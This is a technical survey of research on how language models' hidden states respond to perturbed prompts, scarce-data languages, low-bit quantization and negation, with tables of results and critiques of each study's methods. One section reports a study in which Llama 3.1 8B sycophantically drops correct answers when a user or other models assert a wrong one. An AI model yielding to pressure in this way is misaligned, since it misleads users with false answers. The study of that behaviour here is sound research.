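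$$\|\delta + J\delta\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2 + \|J\delta\|^2 + 2\,\delta^\top J\delta$$

Suppose $\delta$ has length 1 and the response has length 0.5. If the response points the same way as $\delta$, the difference grows to 1.5. If it points the opposite way, the difference shrinks to 0.5. If it points at right angles, the difference grows to about 1.12, and 32 such steps would multiply it by about 36. A component therefore shrinks a difference only if its response points far enough in the opposite direction.

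Normalization limits the growth of the difference between hidden states by removing the part that lies along the hidden state and dividing the rest by the state's length. If earlier layers have made the state ten times as long, a difference of the same size is only a tenth as large when it reaches the next component.

Jaca and colleagues added tiny random changes to the starting vectors of two small models. The differences grew quickly in the first few layers, leveled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers. These changes are much smaller than those caused by replacing one token with another, so a real rewording may behave differently. The pattern also varies by model. In the typo study by Labiosa and colleagues, the early difference partly shrank in two models but mostly kept growing with depth in three others.

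How much a small difference grows also depends on whether consecutive layers stretch similar directions. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found that training makes each layer of Pythia stretch small differences more, but also makes the directions stretched by consecutive layers less aligned. Each layer is therefore less likely to further stretch a difference that the previous layer stretched.

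Absorbing every difference would be a fault as well, since a model that did so would miss an added "not".

### From one different token to a different answer

A difference that survives to the last layer changes the output only if it changes which token has the highest logit. Suppose a model is working out a sum, and a rewording lowers the logit of the right token by 0.2. The model still picks that token if it was ahead by 3, but if it was ahead by only 0.1, the model picks another token and continues from there.

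In the main model that Jaca and colleagues tested, about 90 percent of the pairs followed this pattern. The two runs at first produced identical text, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs separated rapidly because every later token depended on it. When the model could attend only to a medium-sized window of recent tokens, some runs never separated. Identical new tokens filled the window and pushed out the altered prompt before the difference could change which token the model chose.

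An added word can do more harm when a model must answer briefly, even though short answers leave less room for such a split. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) appended a single word, such as "banana", to 900 questions and forced seven models to answer with one token. Accuracy fell in all seven, significantly in six. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant. The word may mainly have disturbed the start of the answer, which matters less when the model can write a sentence before giving the result.

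Shimgekar and colleagues also traced internal features in three small models. On science questions, features sensitive to the added words became more active, while the more stable features tended to become less active. The researchers suggest that the added word diverts computation from the question. But they had selected the sensitive features because the activity of those features varied with the added word, and one of them responds to "banana" itself. That feature would become more active even if the model registered the word and ignored it.

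Longer answers can also help a model recover from damage. In the experiment with invisible characters, Zhuo and colleagues gave Qwen3 30B one example of writing out the clean problem before solving it. With the model's extended reasoning mode off, this raised accuracy from 43.4 to 78.8 percent. The clean copy gives later tokens an undamaged version of the problem to attend to, so they depend less on the damaged one.

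## Do languages with little training data get poorer representations?

In most of the models measured, the hidden states for languages with little training data are more alike than those for English or Spanish. In the last layer, they also tend to be spread less evenly across the available directions. It is much less clear that this makes the models worse at those languages, because training that pushed the states apart hardly improved the models' answers.

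### Thirty languages in nine models

Meyer and Buys compared 30 languages in nine base models with 1 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The developers of these models don't publish their training data, so the researchers used the amount of text in each language in MADLAD-400, a public web collection, as a stand-in. They sorted the languages into five tiers, from more than 200 billion characters (English, Dutch) to fewer than 100 million (Wolof, Luganda). They ran translations of the same sentences through every model and calculated mean cosine similarity and IsoScore at each layer.

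The table gives the rank correlation between languages' data size and their score on each measure, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If languages with less data have more degenerate representations, the correlation should be negative for cosine similarity and positive for IsoScore.

| Model | Measure | Input | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
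| Llama 3.1 8B | Cosine similarity | −0.52 | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.90 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IsoScore | 0.72 | −0.26 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 8B | Cosine similarity | −0.56 | −0.73 | −0.89 | −0.89 | −0.58 |
| Qwen3 8B | IsoScore | 0.45 | −0.33 | −0.17 | −0.39 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Cosine similarity | −0.52 | 0.38 | −0.71 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Gemma 3 12B | IsoScore | 0.30 | −0.27 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

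The final layer is the only depth at which both correlations have the expected sign in all nine models. Some are weak even there, and with 30 languages, the values of 0.25 for Gemma 3 12B could easily be due to chance. For the input vectors, the only exception is a correlation of −0.04 in the smallest Gemma, so part of the difference exists before the first layer.

In the middle layers of Llama and Qwen, languages with less training data tend to have higher cosine similarity between tokens, but not consistently lower IsoScore. An offset shared by all tokens of a language could produce this pattern, since it would change cosine similarity but not IsoScore. Massive activations could also hide differences in IsoScore between languages if the samples included the first token of each sentence.

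### Is it the amount of data?

Amharic did not fit the trend for its amount of data. It is the only language of the 30 that doesn't use the Latin script, and it shares no tokens with the others. Its states therefore start from a separate set of vectors and stay distinct throughout the layers. The trend holds with or without Amharic.

Unlike in the other families, cosine similarity in Gemma stays high through most layers and falls sharply in the last one. A quarter of the way through the layers, the correlation is reversed in all three Gemma models, so languages with more data have more similar states. Meyer and Buys suggest that Gemma's extra normalization after each component limits how far the vectors can spread, and that its larger vocabulary requires more distinct states at the end. Differences between languages are largest in Llama and smallest in Gemma, which is also the strongest of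 the three families in many languages.

The tiers differ in region as well as data size. All 13 languages in the upper two tiers are European or Turkish, and all 17 in the lower three are from Africa. But in many layers of Llama and Qwen, similarity rises from each tier to the one below it, including between the three African tiers, which suggests that data size matters too.

Tokenizers could also contribute, because they split unfamiliar languages into more fragments. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B needed an average of 27 tokens per sentence in English and 55 for the same sentences in Jinghpaw, a language of Myanmar. Short fragments recur more often, and the model starts from the same vector each time. A random pair of tokens may therefore look more alike even if the model represents the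 words equally well.

The number of tokens also affects Sakajo and colleagues' main result. They linked the tokens of a sentence into a tree according to the distances between their hidden states, counted the insertions and deletions needed to turn the English tree into another language's, and divided by the size of the larger tree. In multilingual models, the trees of languages with little data were further from English than those of other languages, although the averaged states of all the languages had a cosine similarity with English of about 0.9. But turning an English tree of 27 tokens into a tree of 55 takes at least 28 insertions, so the distance is at least 0.51 whatever the hidden states contain. For German, with 35 tokens, the minimum is 0.23.

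### Training the states apart

The usual way to adapt a model to a language is continued pretraining, which means more next-token training on text in that language. Meyer and Buys did this separately for ten African languages in all nine models, with 6 to 152 million words per language. They compared the plain method with two versions that add a penalty to the ordinary prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$. The first, CosReg, penalizes the average cosine similarity of the $M$ tokens in a training batch:

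$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CosReg}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}$$

The second, I-STAR, comes from Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, and penalizes uneven use of dimensions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{I-STAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} + \lambda\,(1-\mathrm{IsoScore}^\star)$$

$\mathrm{IsoScore}^\star$ is a version of IsoScore that can be optimized during training. A batch has too few tokens to reliably estimate the variance in thousands of dimensions, so the calculation mixes in an estimate from a much larger sample. Both penalties had a weight $\lambda$ of 1 and applied only to the final layer.

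The scores below are percentages averaged over the ten languages on three kinds of test: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering exam questions and solving math problems.

| Model | Cosine change, plain | Cosine change, CosReg | Score before | Plain | CosReg | I-STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.020 | −0.204 | 24.2 | 25.9 | 26.3 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.095 | −0.491 | 23.9 | 23.7 | 23.6 | 23.8 |
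| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.020 | −0.202 | 23.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.004 | −0.691 | 25.0 | 25.2 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.054 | −0.180 | 33.0 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 36.2 |

CosReg greatly lowered cosine similarity, but across all nine models it beat plain training by an average of less than 0.1 points. Its clearest gains were in math, where Gemma 3 12B's score rose from 15.6 to 16.5 percent with no worked examples in the prompt but stayed at 28.2 percent with eight. Neither penalty consistently improved the four smaller models. These models scored close to chance on the two multiple-choice tests, so those tests could hardly have shown an improvement.

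I-STAR raised IsoScore by only 0.001 to 0.029, but the rise of 0.027 in Llama 3.1 8B corresponds to about 110 more effective dimensions out of 4,096. The rise of 0.001 in Qwen3 8B corresponds to about four. Meyer and Buys conclude that keeping vectors apart matters more than using the dimensions evenly. The evidence for this is weak, since results with the two penalties never differed by more than 0.4 points in the table, and I-STAR did better in Qwen3 4B.

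### Cause or symptom?

Models whose states moved apart did not consistently improve the most, as they should have if similar states caused the poor performance. Under plain training, Gemma 3 12B improved the most even though its cosine similarity rose. Qwen3 4B's similarity fell, but its score also fell slightly. With CosReg, Qwen3 8B had by far the largest change in geometry but gained only 0.1 points over plain training.

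This doesn't prove that the geometry is harmless, because CosReg may correct only its appearance. Rudman and Eickhoff found that CosReg shifts the average vector but doesn't make the use of dimensions more even, and the results in the African languages agree. Removing a shared offset lowers the cosine between two vectors but doesn't move them any further apart. Suppose training removes the same vector $c$ from every final state. Leaving normalization aside, the logits become

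$$(h-c)\,W_U = hW_U - cW_U$$

Each token's logit changes by the same amount in every context, so the model gets no better at telling contexts apart.

Scarce data could also cause both the geometry and the errors without either causing the other. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models under varied settings and measured the effective rank of the output matrix. The best models often had a high rank, but so did many poor ones. Small training batches and weak weight decay (a pull of all weights towards zero) lowered the rank, but their effects on performance varied. Final-layer hidden states differed little between models and didn't explain which ones did well.

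Those experiments also bear on an earlier argument that collapse limits small models. The 2024 paper *Why do small language models underperform?* reported that in the smallest Pythia models, last-layer anisotropy rose abruptly around the point in training where performance stopped improving. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model of nearly the same design as the 14-million-parameter Pythia, and it neither lost rank nor got worse. When they used less data and smaller batches, its rank fell considerably, but its loss still didn't rise. However, their largest model had only 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, and none of the experiments compared languages.

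Older work on isotropy, the even use of dimensions, disagrees about whether it helps:

- Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, improved multilingual BERT on semantic similarity by making its vectors more isotropic.
- Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, found that models tuned on translated sentence pairs were more isotropic and better at matching sentences across languages.
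- *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) reports that no correction method consistently improved three models on language-understanding tasks, and one method sometimes did severe damage.
- Rudman and Eickhoff got better results on most of nine tasks by making the vectors *less* isotropic.

The type of task may explain much of the disagreement. Similarity tests often use the cosine between two vectors as the answer, so removing a shared offset directly improves the measurement. A model tuned for classification learns weights that can cancel the offset and amplify a weak direction. Rudman and Eickhoff also argue that subtracting the average improves results on similarity tests for reasons unrelated to isotropy. Generating text in Hausa is more like classification, which may be why the penalties had so little effect there.

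### Few experts in the deepest layers

Many recent models replace the MLP in each layer with a set of smaller MLPs called experts. A router uses a token's hidden state to score each expert, then sends the token to the few with the highest scores. This design, called a mixture of experts, can collapse in a different way, with most tokens going to the same few experts.

In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026) ran translated talks through Qwen3 30B, which has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, and calculated the entropy of the experts' shares of tokens. In most layers it was 5.0 to 5.5 bits, equivalent to 32 to 45 equally used experts. In the last layers it fell sharply for Hebrew and much less for English, which means that Hebrew tokens became more concentrated in a few experts. Japanese had a similar drop, as did Hebrew in Nemotron 3 Nano,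 a model that combines attention with another type of layer.

The team tried several remedies. A standard penalty for uneven use of experts destabilized training at its default strength, and training without it left the routing close to its original state. Continued pretraining on 60 percent Hebrew and 40 percent English text worked better with the penalty at a tenth of its default strength. This largely removed the drop in Nemotron and reduced the drop in Qwen, where the number of experts that both languages used about equally rose from 56 to 87. For Japanese, the team examined existing versions of Qwen. Continued pretraining had largely corrected the routing, but fine-tuning on example answers alone had left the deepest layers almost unchanged.

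Average scores rose from 61.9 to 62.7 in the Hebrew Qwen and from 65.6 to 68.0 in Nemotron. Nearly all of Nemotron's gain came from Israeli trivia questions, where accuracy rose from 58 to 72 percent. The new training text may have contained the answers. Since training changed both the model's knowledge and its routing, the scores can't show whether better routing helped.

It is also uncertain whether scarce data causes the drop. Sakajo and colleagues class Japanese as a high- or medium-data language. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that final-layer entropy fell for non-English languages generally. They suggest that a small group of experts produces all non-English output, while many experts can produce English. Scarcity still seems to play a part, because tokens within a text shared experts most often in the languages with the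 least data.

Bandarkar and colleagues intervened in the middle layers instead, favouring the experts that English math problems activate. This raised average accuracy on non-English math by 1.4 to 2.6 points in three models. The same kind of intervention slightly outside those layers made the models worse.

### Evidence for an earlier deficit

Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, found that features of Gemma 2 2B were less active in languages with less training data, and that the gap was largest near the input. They identified the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into a few active features, many of which correspond to a recognizable topic or pattern. They collected English phrases that strongly activated these features, translated them by machine, and compared the activations.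 In languages with less data, such as Malayalam and Hindi, features were 26 percent less active than in Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian at layer 6, and 20 percent less active at layer 25. Poorer translations into the languages with less data could account for some of this gap.

They then trained a small set of added weights to bring the activations closer to those for English. The activations rose substantially, but accuracy on a set of science questions in Malayalam rose by only 1.4 points, from 26.3 percent. Guessing among the four answers would give about 25 percent.

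Behavioural tests also suggest that models have trouble understanding input in some languages. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) attributes most of the gap between languages to failures to understand the question, though it doesn't trace these failures to particular layers. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) instead attributes much of the problem to output, with models reaching the right answer in their middle layers but failing to express it in the target language. Even under this hypothesis, understanding the input can be the problem for some languages. In Telugu, the multilingual model Aya 23 often had no correct answer in any middle layer for later layers to translate.

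## What does storing the weights with fewer bits destroy?

Models normally store each weight as a 16-bit number, so the 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up about 16 gigabytes. Quantization rounds the weights to a small set of allowed values, which cuts this to about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits or 2 gigabytes at 2 bits. Most models still work well at 4 bits, but the most common rounding methods make them useless at 2 bits, and the damage inside the model looks different from the damage at 4 bits. Newer methods avoid this failure at 2 bits.

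### Rounding a weight

With $N$ bits, a weight can take $2^N$ values. A simple method spaces these values evenly between the smallest and the largest weight in a group. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoQ*, give the formula

$$w_Q = \alpha\,\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w-\beta}{\alpha}\right)+\beta, \qquad \alpha=\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^N-1}, \qquad \beta=w_{\min}$$

If the weights in a group range from −0.3 to 0.3, the allowed values are 0.04 apart at 4 bits. At 2 bits, only −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 remain. Three weights from this group then become:

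| | Original | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Second weight | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Third weight | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Sum | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

If a neuron's inputs are all 1, it computes the sum of these weights. Rounding the weights to 4 bits hardly changes the sum, but rounding them to 2 bits reverses its sign. The sign matters in Llama's MLPs because each neuron has a gate that passes a signal when the gate's input is clearly positive and mostly blocks it when the input is negative.

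GPTQ, a widely used method, reduces the overall error by rounding a layer's weights in sequence and adjusting the remaining ones to compensate. It needs only a small sample of text and no retraining.

### Factual recall at 4 and 2 bits

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues quantized four models with GPTQ and tested them on 39 types of fact, using prompts such as "The capital of France is". The 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B missed 27 percent of the facts that the original got right (2,116 of 7,777). Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each lost about 12 percent. At 2 bits, accuracy fell to zero.

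The researchers then examined the facts that the 4-bit models had missed. At 4 bits, the right answer usually still ranked among the top few tokens. The logit lens showed it gaining probability in the middle and late layers, though less than in the original model. At 2 bits, the right answer ranked in the thousands, and the model produced common words such as "the" instead. The logit lens showed no sign of the answer at any layer.

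Patching gave a similar contrast. Inserting the original model's hidden state at the last token of the subject ("France") in an early layer made the right answer much more likely at 4 bits but had no visible effect at 2 bits. A partial recovery could have gone unnoticed, however, because the test measured the answer's probability, which hardly changes when a token moves from rank 10,000 to rank 100. A second test zeroed hidden states and measured how far the answer's probability fell, but this reveals little about the 2-bit model, where the probability was near zero to begin with.

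Measurements inside Llama don't have this problem:

| Comparison with the original model | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gate inputs with the opposite sign | few | over 30% |
| Overlap of the most active 1% of MLP neurons | high | about 0.1 |
| Cosine similarity of MLP outputs | about 0.8 | near 0 |
| Similarity of the 50 main directions of the hidden states | over 0.8 | near 0 |
| Alignment of the error with the original's main directions | about 0.3 | about 0.8 |

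The overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. A value of 0.1 means that the two models share about 26 of their 143 most active neurons. Two random sets would share one or two, so the 2-bit layers keep a little of the original pattern, but not enough to produce a similar output.

Zhou and colleagues interpret the last row to mean that the 2-bit error directly interferes with the model's main features, while the 4-bit error resembles random noise. But the high alignment may just be another sign that the original signal is missing. The error is $E = A_Q - A$, where $A$ contains the original hidden states and $A_Q$ the quantized ones. If the quantized states were all zero, the error would be $-A$, which aligns perfectly with the original directions.

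The researchers call the 4-bit failure "signal degradation", in which the layers still perform their functions but less precisely, and the 2-bit failure "computation collapse", in which the layers no longer perform them.

### Attempts to reverse the damage at 2 bits

To see whether healthy layers could recover from early damage, the team rounded only the first layers of Llama to 2 bits and left the rest at full precision:

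| Layers at 2 bits | Accuracy on facts the 4-bit model knew | Accuracy on facts the 4-bit model missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| First layer | 65.5% | 15.0% |
| First two | 41.7% | 5.3% |
| First three | 24.7% | 2.5% |
| First four | 10.7% | 1.0% |
| First six | 2.5% | 0.4% |

When two layers were damaged, the 30 intact ones could not restore most of the answers. The table shows a steady decline, although Zhou and colleagues describe the damage as instantaneous. One damaged layer leaves about two thirds of the sturdier facts intact, and each of the next three damaged layers removes between a third and somewhat over half of what remains. Errors therefore accumulate at 2 bits too, but much faster.

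The reverse test kept the first layers at 8 or 4 bits and rounded the later ones to 2 bits. The cosine similarity between the hidden states and the original model's stayed above 0.9 until the first 2-bit layer, where it collapsed. The skip connection carries the hidden state past that layer unchanged, so the layer must add a wrong vector large enough to overwhelm it. This is the best evidence that the layer's computation is broken, because its input was still close to the original's.

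The team also tried EoRA, which adds a low-rank matrix to each rounded weight matrix to cancel the most harmful part of the error. Neither this nor keeping sensitive weights at higher precision repaired the 2-bit model. A low-rank matrix can correct errors in only a limited number of directions, but rounding errors tend to spread over nearly all of them.

### A repair without training at 4 bits

At 4 bits, keeping either the first two layers or the most vulnerable weights at higher precision, depending on the model, helped considerably and raised the average to at most 4.25 bits per weight. The method then amplified the logits of the layer with the most confident prediction. Scaling all of a layer's logits equally can't change which token ranks first, so the benefit must come from giving that layer's prediction more influence on the answer.

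| Model | Missed facts restored by extra precision | With amplification as well |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.9% | 75.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 40.2% | 79.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.9% | 64.1% |

These figures probably overstate the benefit. They cover only facts that the 4-bit model had missed, so they don't count any correct answers that the repair broke. The amplification factor also ranged from 2 to 9 across models, and if the team tuned it on the same facts, the repair may work less well on others.

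Many of the facts were also missed only narrowly. AWQ, another 4-bit method, got 28 percent of Llama's missed facts right without any repair, and even its 3-bit version got 18 percent. The repair did much better, but it is fairer to compare it with AWQ's 28 percent than with GPTQ's score, which is zero by definition.

### Newer methods at 2 bits

*LC-QAT* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 2-bit versions of Qwen3 8B on six question-answering tests. The original model averaged 74.1 percent. The version made with GPTQ scored 37.3 percent, about the same as guessing, but those made with two newer methods, QuIP# and QTIP, scored 67.6 and 72.0 percent.

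QuIP# and QTIP both first rotate the weights so that few of them are extreme, then round several weights together. QuIP# stores eight weights as one of 65,536 patterns. Rounding each of the eight separately to one of four values would also allow 65,536 combinations (4⁸), but these form an even grid that includes many unlikely ones. QuIP# places its patterns closer to where the weights usually lie, so the average error is smaller. *Leech Lattice Vector Quantization for Efficient LLM Compression* (van der Ouderaa, van Baalen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method, which rounds 24 weights at a time, gives better results at 2 bits than QuIP# or QTIP.

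These methods don't depend on retraining. *QTIP* (2024) reports that a version of its method without fine-tuning raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia text only from 5.12 to 6.82. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a collapsed model needs fine-tuning or similar reconstruction, but rounding the original weights again with a better method can also work. Low-rank compensation may help too. *Sliced-Wasserstein Distribution Alignment Loss Improves the Ultra-Low-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ApiQ, which chooses the rounded weights and the low-rank matrices together, produces usable 2-bit models.

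A model can avoid collapse and still lose accuracy. In tests by Wang and colleagues, storing the smaller Qwen3 1.7B at 2 bits with QTIP lowered its average score from 64.1 to 58.9 percent. Guessing gives about 37.5 percent on these tests, so the model lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. This loss looks more like signal degradation than collapse, but test scores alone don't show what happens in the layers.

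Compressing more than the weights makes collapse more likely. In *Few Bits, One Law*, Yi, Elgamal and colleagues (2026) note that compression methods that don't retrain the model often fail when the hidden states and the stored keys and values also use few bits. They got much better results by applying all of this rounding during training.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, such training moved weights by 10 to 20 percent at 3 and 4 bits and by about 40 percent at 2 bits or fewer. They call the smaller change "compensation" and the larger one "reconstruction", which matches the two failure modes well. But allowed values are also much further apart at 2 bits, so a weight has to move further just to reach the next one.

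### Telling a weak signal from a broken computation

Either of the two failures can cause a low score. The 3-bit Llama solved only 10 percent of the GSM8K math problems, compared with 57 percent for the original, but other results suggest a weakened signal rather than collapse. It scored 49 percent on MMLU, and its hidden states partly returned to the original's main directions in the deeper layers. A long solution requires many correct steps, so even a moderately weakened signal can ruin it. The 2-bit version scored 24 percent on MMLU and 1 percent on GSM8K, and its main directions never recovered.

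A quick check is to see where the quantized model ranks the right answer on questions that the original model answers correctly with a single token. If the answer is usually second or third, the model has probably kept the information. If it ranks in the thousands, the next step is to give each quantized layer the original model's hidden state and compare what it adds with what the original layer adds. Similar outputs suggest that small errors are building up across layers, so protecting a few sensitive weights may be enough. If some layers' outputs are unrelated to the original's even with clean input, those layers need different weights, because improving the input won't help.

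The same test applies to other kinds of damage. A misspelled prompt leaves the weights intact, so the model's layers would pass, but fine-tuning can change the layers.

### Collapse while training with few bits

A model trained with few bits per weight from the start can also fail partway through training. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained models of 2.5 to 50 million parameters on invented biographies, with most weights limited to three values (1.58 bits each). Because the researchers knew how much information the biographies contained, they could estimate from the loss how many bits of it a model had learned.

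By this measure, the smallest three-value model learned 36 percent as much as its full-precision counterpart, and the largest only 6 percent. The 25- and 50-million-parameter models first learned more, then lost most of it. The timing of the loss depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step and usually falls during training. When the researchers held 25-million-parameter models at rates between 0.0001 and 0.0002, all eight runs collapsed. Returning to a higher, safe rate didn't restore what three collapsed models had lost.

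The cause was in the output matrix. The models never learned people's birth months, so the error on the month persisted, and training kept changing the rows that predict the month. In one run, the average length of these rows grew from 18.5 to 41.7, while the other rows shrank slightly. The largest logit for a month rose from 431 to 11,879, and the model became extremely confident in month predictions that were no better than guesses.

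Leaving out the month, or making it predictable from the person's first name, prevented the collapse. Cutting the output matrix's learning rate to a tenth also prevented it. So did keeping the overall learning rate high until the last tenth of training, which made the final measured knowledge 2.7 times as high in the 25-million-parameter models.

Much of the knowledge that seems lost may still be in the models. Guessing evenly among 12 months gives a loss of 2.5 nats, but one collapsed model had a loss of 9.1 on the month. The knowledge measure subtracts the difference of 6.6 nats, or 9.5 bits per person, from what the model knows about that person's other attributes, even though its predictions of names, cities and birth years had hardly changed. A second measure, based on how well the model compresses the biographies, showed no drop, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge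 is lost. Still, even with the best training schedule, the three-value models had only about a quarter of the full-precision models' knowledge.

Rounding during the calculations can also make training collapse, even when the stored weights are precise. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, reproduced such a failure in a small GPT-2 model whose attention code kept running totals in 16 bits. All six runs collapsed within 1,400 steps, but the two runs with 32-bit totals did not. Rounding the gradients of the MLPs or value matrices instead led to the same failure, in which the query weights grew out of control. Normalizing the queries and keys prevented the failure.

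When Xie and colleagues injected the attention error directly, all five training runs collapsed, but none of four did when they randomized the signs of an equally large error. The size of the error alone therefore did not determine whether a run collapsed. Errors that keep pushing the weights in the same direction add up over many steps, whereas random ones mostly cancel out.

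## Is the meaning lost, or present and misread?

A wrong answer may come from lost information or from information that later layers misread. A common test to tell the two apart applies a probe to the runs that end in a wrong answer. Researchers first train the probe on undamaged runs and then freeze it. On questions with four possible answers, a probe with no information would score 25 percent. The usual interpretation is:

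- **Well above 25 percent:** the states still hold the right answer, so the fault lies in how later computation uses it.
- **About 25 percent:** the information is lost.
- **Well below 25 percent:** a particular wrong answer has taken the place of the right one, which researchers call substitution.

A probe score of 25 percent can mislead. The information may only have moved to other directions, where a newly trained probe could detect it. The score may also average two outcomes. If damage leaves the right answer intact in a quarter of the runs and replaces it with a wrong one in the rest, the probe scores 25 percent even though every run contains a definite answer.

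### A wrong answer that other models agree on

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt others' claims even when they are false. They chose 400 humanities questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly with more than 80 percent probability. They then added text arguing for a wrong answer and applied a frozen probe to the last layer, at the position where the model writes the answer letter.

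| Source of the wrong answer | Answers that stayed right | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three anonymous arguments | 64% | 63% |
| A user's assertion | 56% | 36% |
| Three named models that declare their agreement | 24% | 19% |
| The same text, presented as the model's own earlier messages | 2% | 1.5% |

Kumarappan and Mujoo interpret the two lowest probe scores as substitution, but the probe may have just read the letter the model was about to write. It was trained on clean questions, where the model always wrote the right letter, so it couldn't learn to distinguish the right letter from the one the model was about to write. In three of the four rows, the probe's accuracy is close to the share of answers that stayed right. If the probe was reading the upcoming letter, a low score adds little to what the wrong answer already shows.

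Patching clean states into the answer position had no effect at layers 10 to 12, but from layer 18 on it restored about 97 percent of the probability that the right answer had lost. The wrong answer therefore reaches this position at around layers 14 to 18, mainly through attention. The states at the question's words may still hold the information needed for the right answer.

The right answer doesn't seem to remain intact at the answer position under pressure. Kumarappan and Mujoo took the average difference between pressured and clean states at layer 25 and subtracted four times this difference from the pressured states. The probability of the suggested answer fell by 32.5 points, but that of the right answer rose by only 10.5. Most of the rest went to the other two wrong answers. Such a large subtraction may have damaged the states in other ways, though resetting individual features to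 their clean values had a similar result.

### Objections to probes

A probe can't show what the model uses, so Jochen Laubrock's *Represented but misread* bases its claims about use on stitching and patching. Interventions also have a weakness, because pushing a state in some direction may change the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Laubrock compared such pushes with pushes in random directions that also carry much of the variance, and treated the results only as a check on consistency.

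A probe can also learn from its labels something the model never computed. Shuffling the labels and testing on new examples can expose a probe that has memorized its training data, but these checks don't rule out this problem, which matters for both main tasks in Laubrock's study.

### Negated statements

Laubrock tested six base models and their post-trained versions. One task was to judge statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true because Bokaro is in India. A probe at the last position of the prompt separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, and perfectly or almost perfectly in the post-trained versions.

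The models' own answers were often much worse. The table gives their AUC, here the chance that a model leans more towards "True" for a random true statement than for a random false one. (The study reports $d' = \sqrt2\,z(\mathrm{AUC})$, where $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.)

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.52 | 0.99 |
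| OLMo 2 7B | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Apertus base model usually ranked the statements in the wrong order, as if the "not" were absent. The Gemma base models are harder to judge because they put at most a third of their probability on the two answer words. In Apertus and OLMo 2, the repair happened during supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training that trains a model to imitate example answers.

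Laubrock concludes that the base models had combined the fact with the negation but didn't use the result. The probes' perfect accuracy doesn't establish this, because every statement in the set contains a "not" and so is true exactly when the city and the country don't match. A probe can score perfectly by detecting whether the two match and reversing the answer, even if the model has ignored the negation.

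Another of Laubrock's results suggests this happened. A probe trained on statements without "not" had an AUC of 0.18 on negated statements in the OLMo 2 base model and 0.16 in Apertus, so the direction that marks truth in plain statements mostly encoded whether the city and country match. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe reached 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 0.98 in Apertus.

A better test would train a probe on a mixture of plain and negated statements. A statement in this mixture is true if it has either a match or a "not", but not both. A linear probe could detect this only if the model had already combined the two features. Until someone runs that test, it remains possible that the base models held both pieces of information but never combined them, which would be neither loss nor misreading.

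### Where fine-tuning repairs the negation

Stitching together layers from the base and fine-tuned models located the repair in the middle of OLMo 2 and Apertus, which both have 32 layers. The answers stayed good when only the first 8 layers came from the base model, but the repair was gone when the first 16 did.

In patching experiments, the repair first appeared at different positions in OLMo 2 and Apertus. In OLMo 2, inserting the fine-tuned model's states at the words of the statement into the base model at layer 12 produced 82 percent of the repair. By layer 16, the states after the statement produced nearly all of it. In Apertus, the states at the statement never produced more than 23 percent, while those after it produced 96 percent by layer 10. The states at the statement produced at most 19 percent of the repair in Gemma 3 4B and at most 45 percent in Gemma 3 12B.

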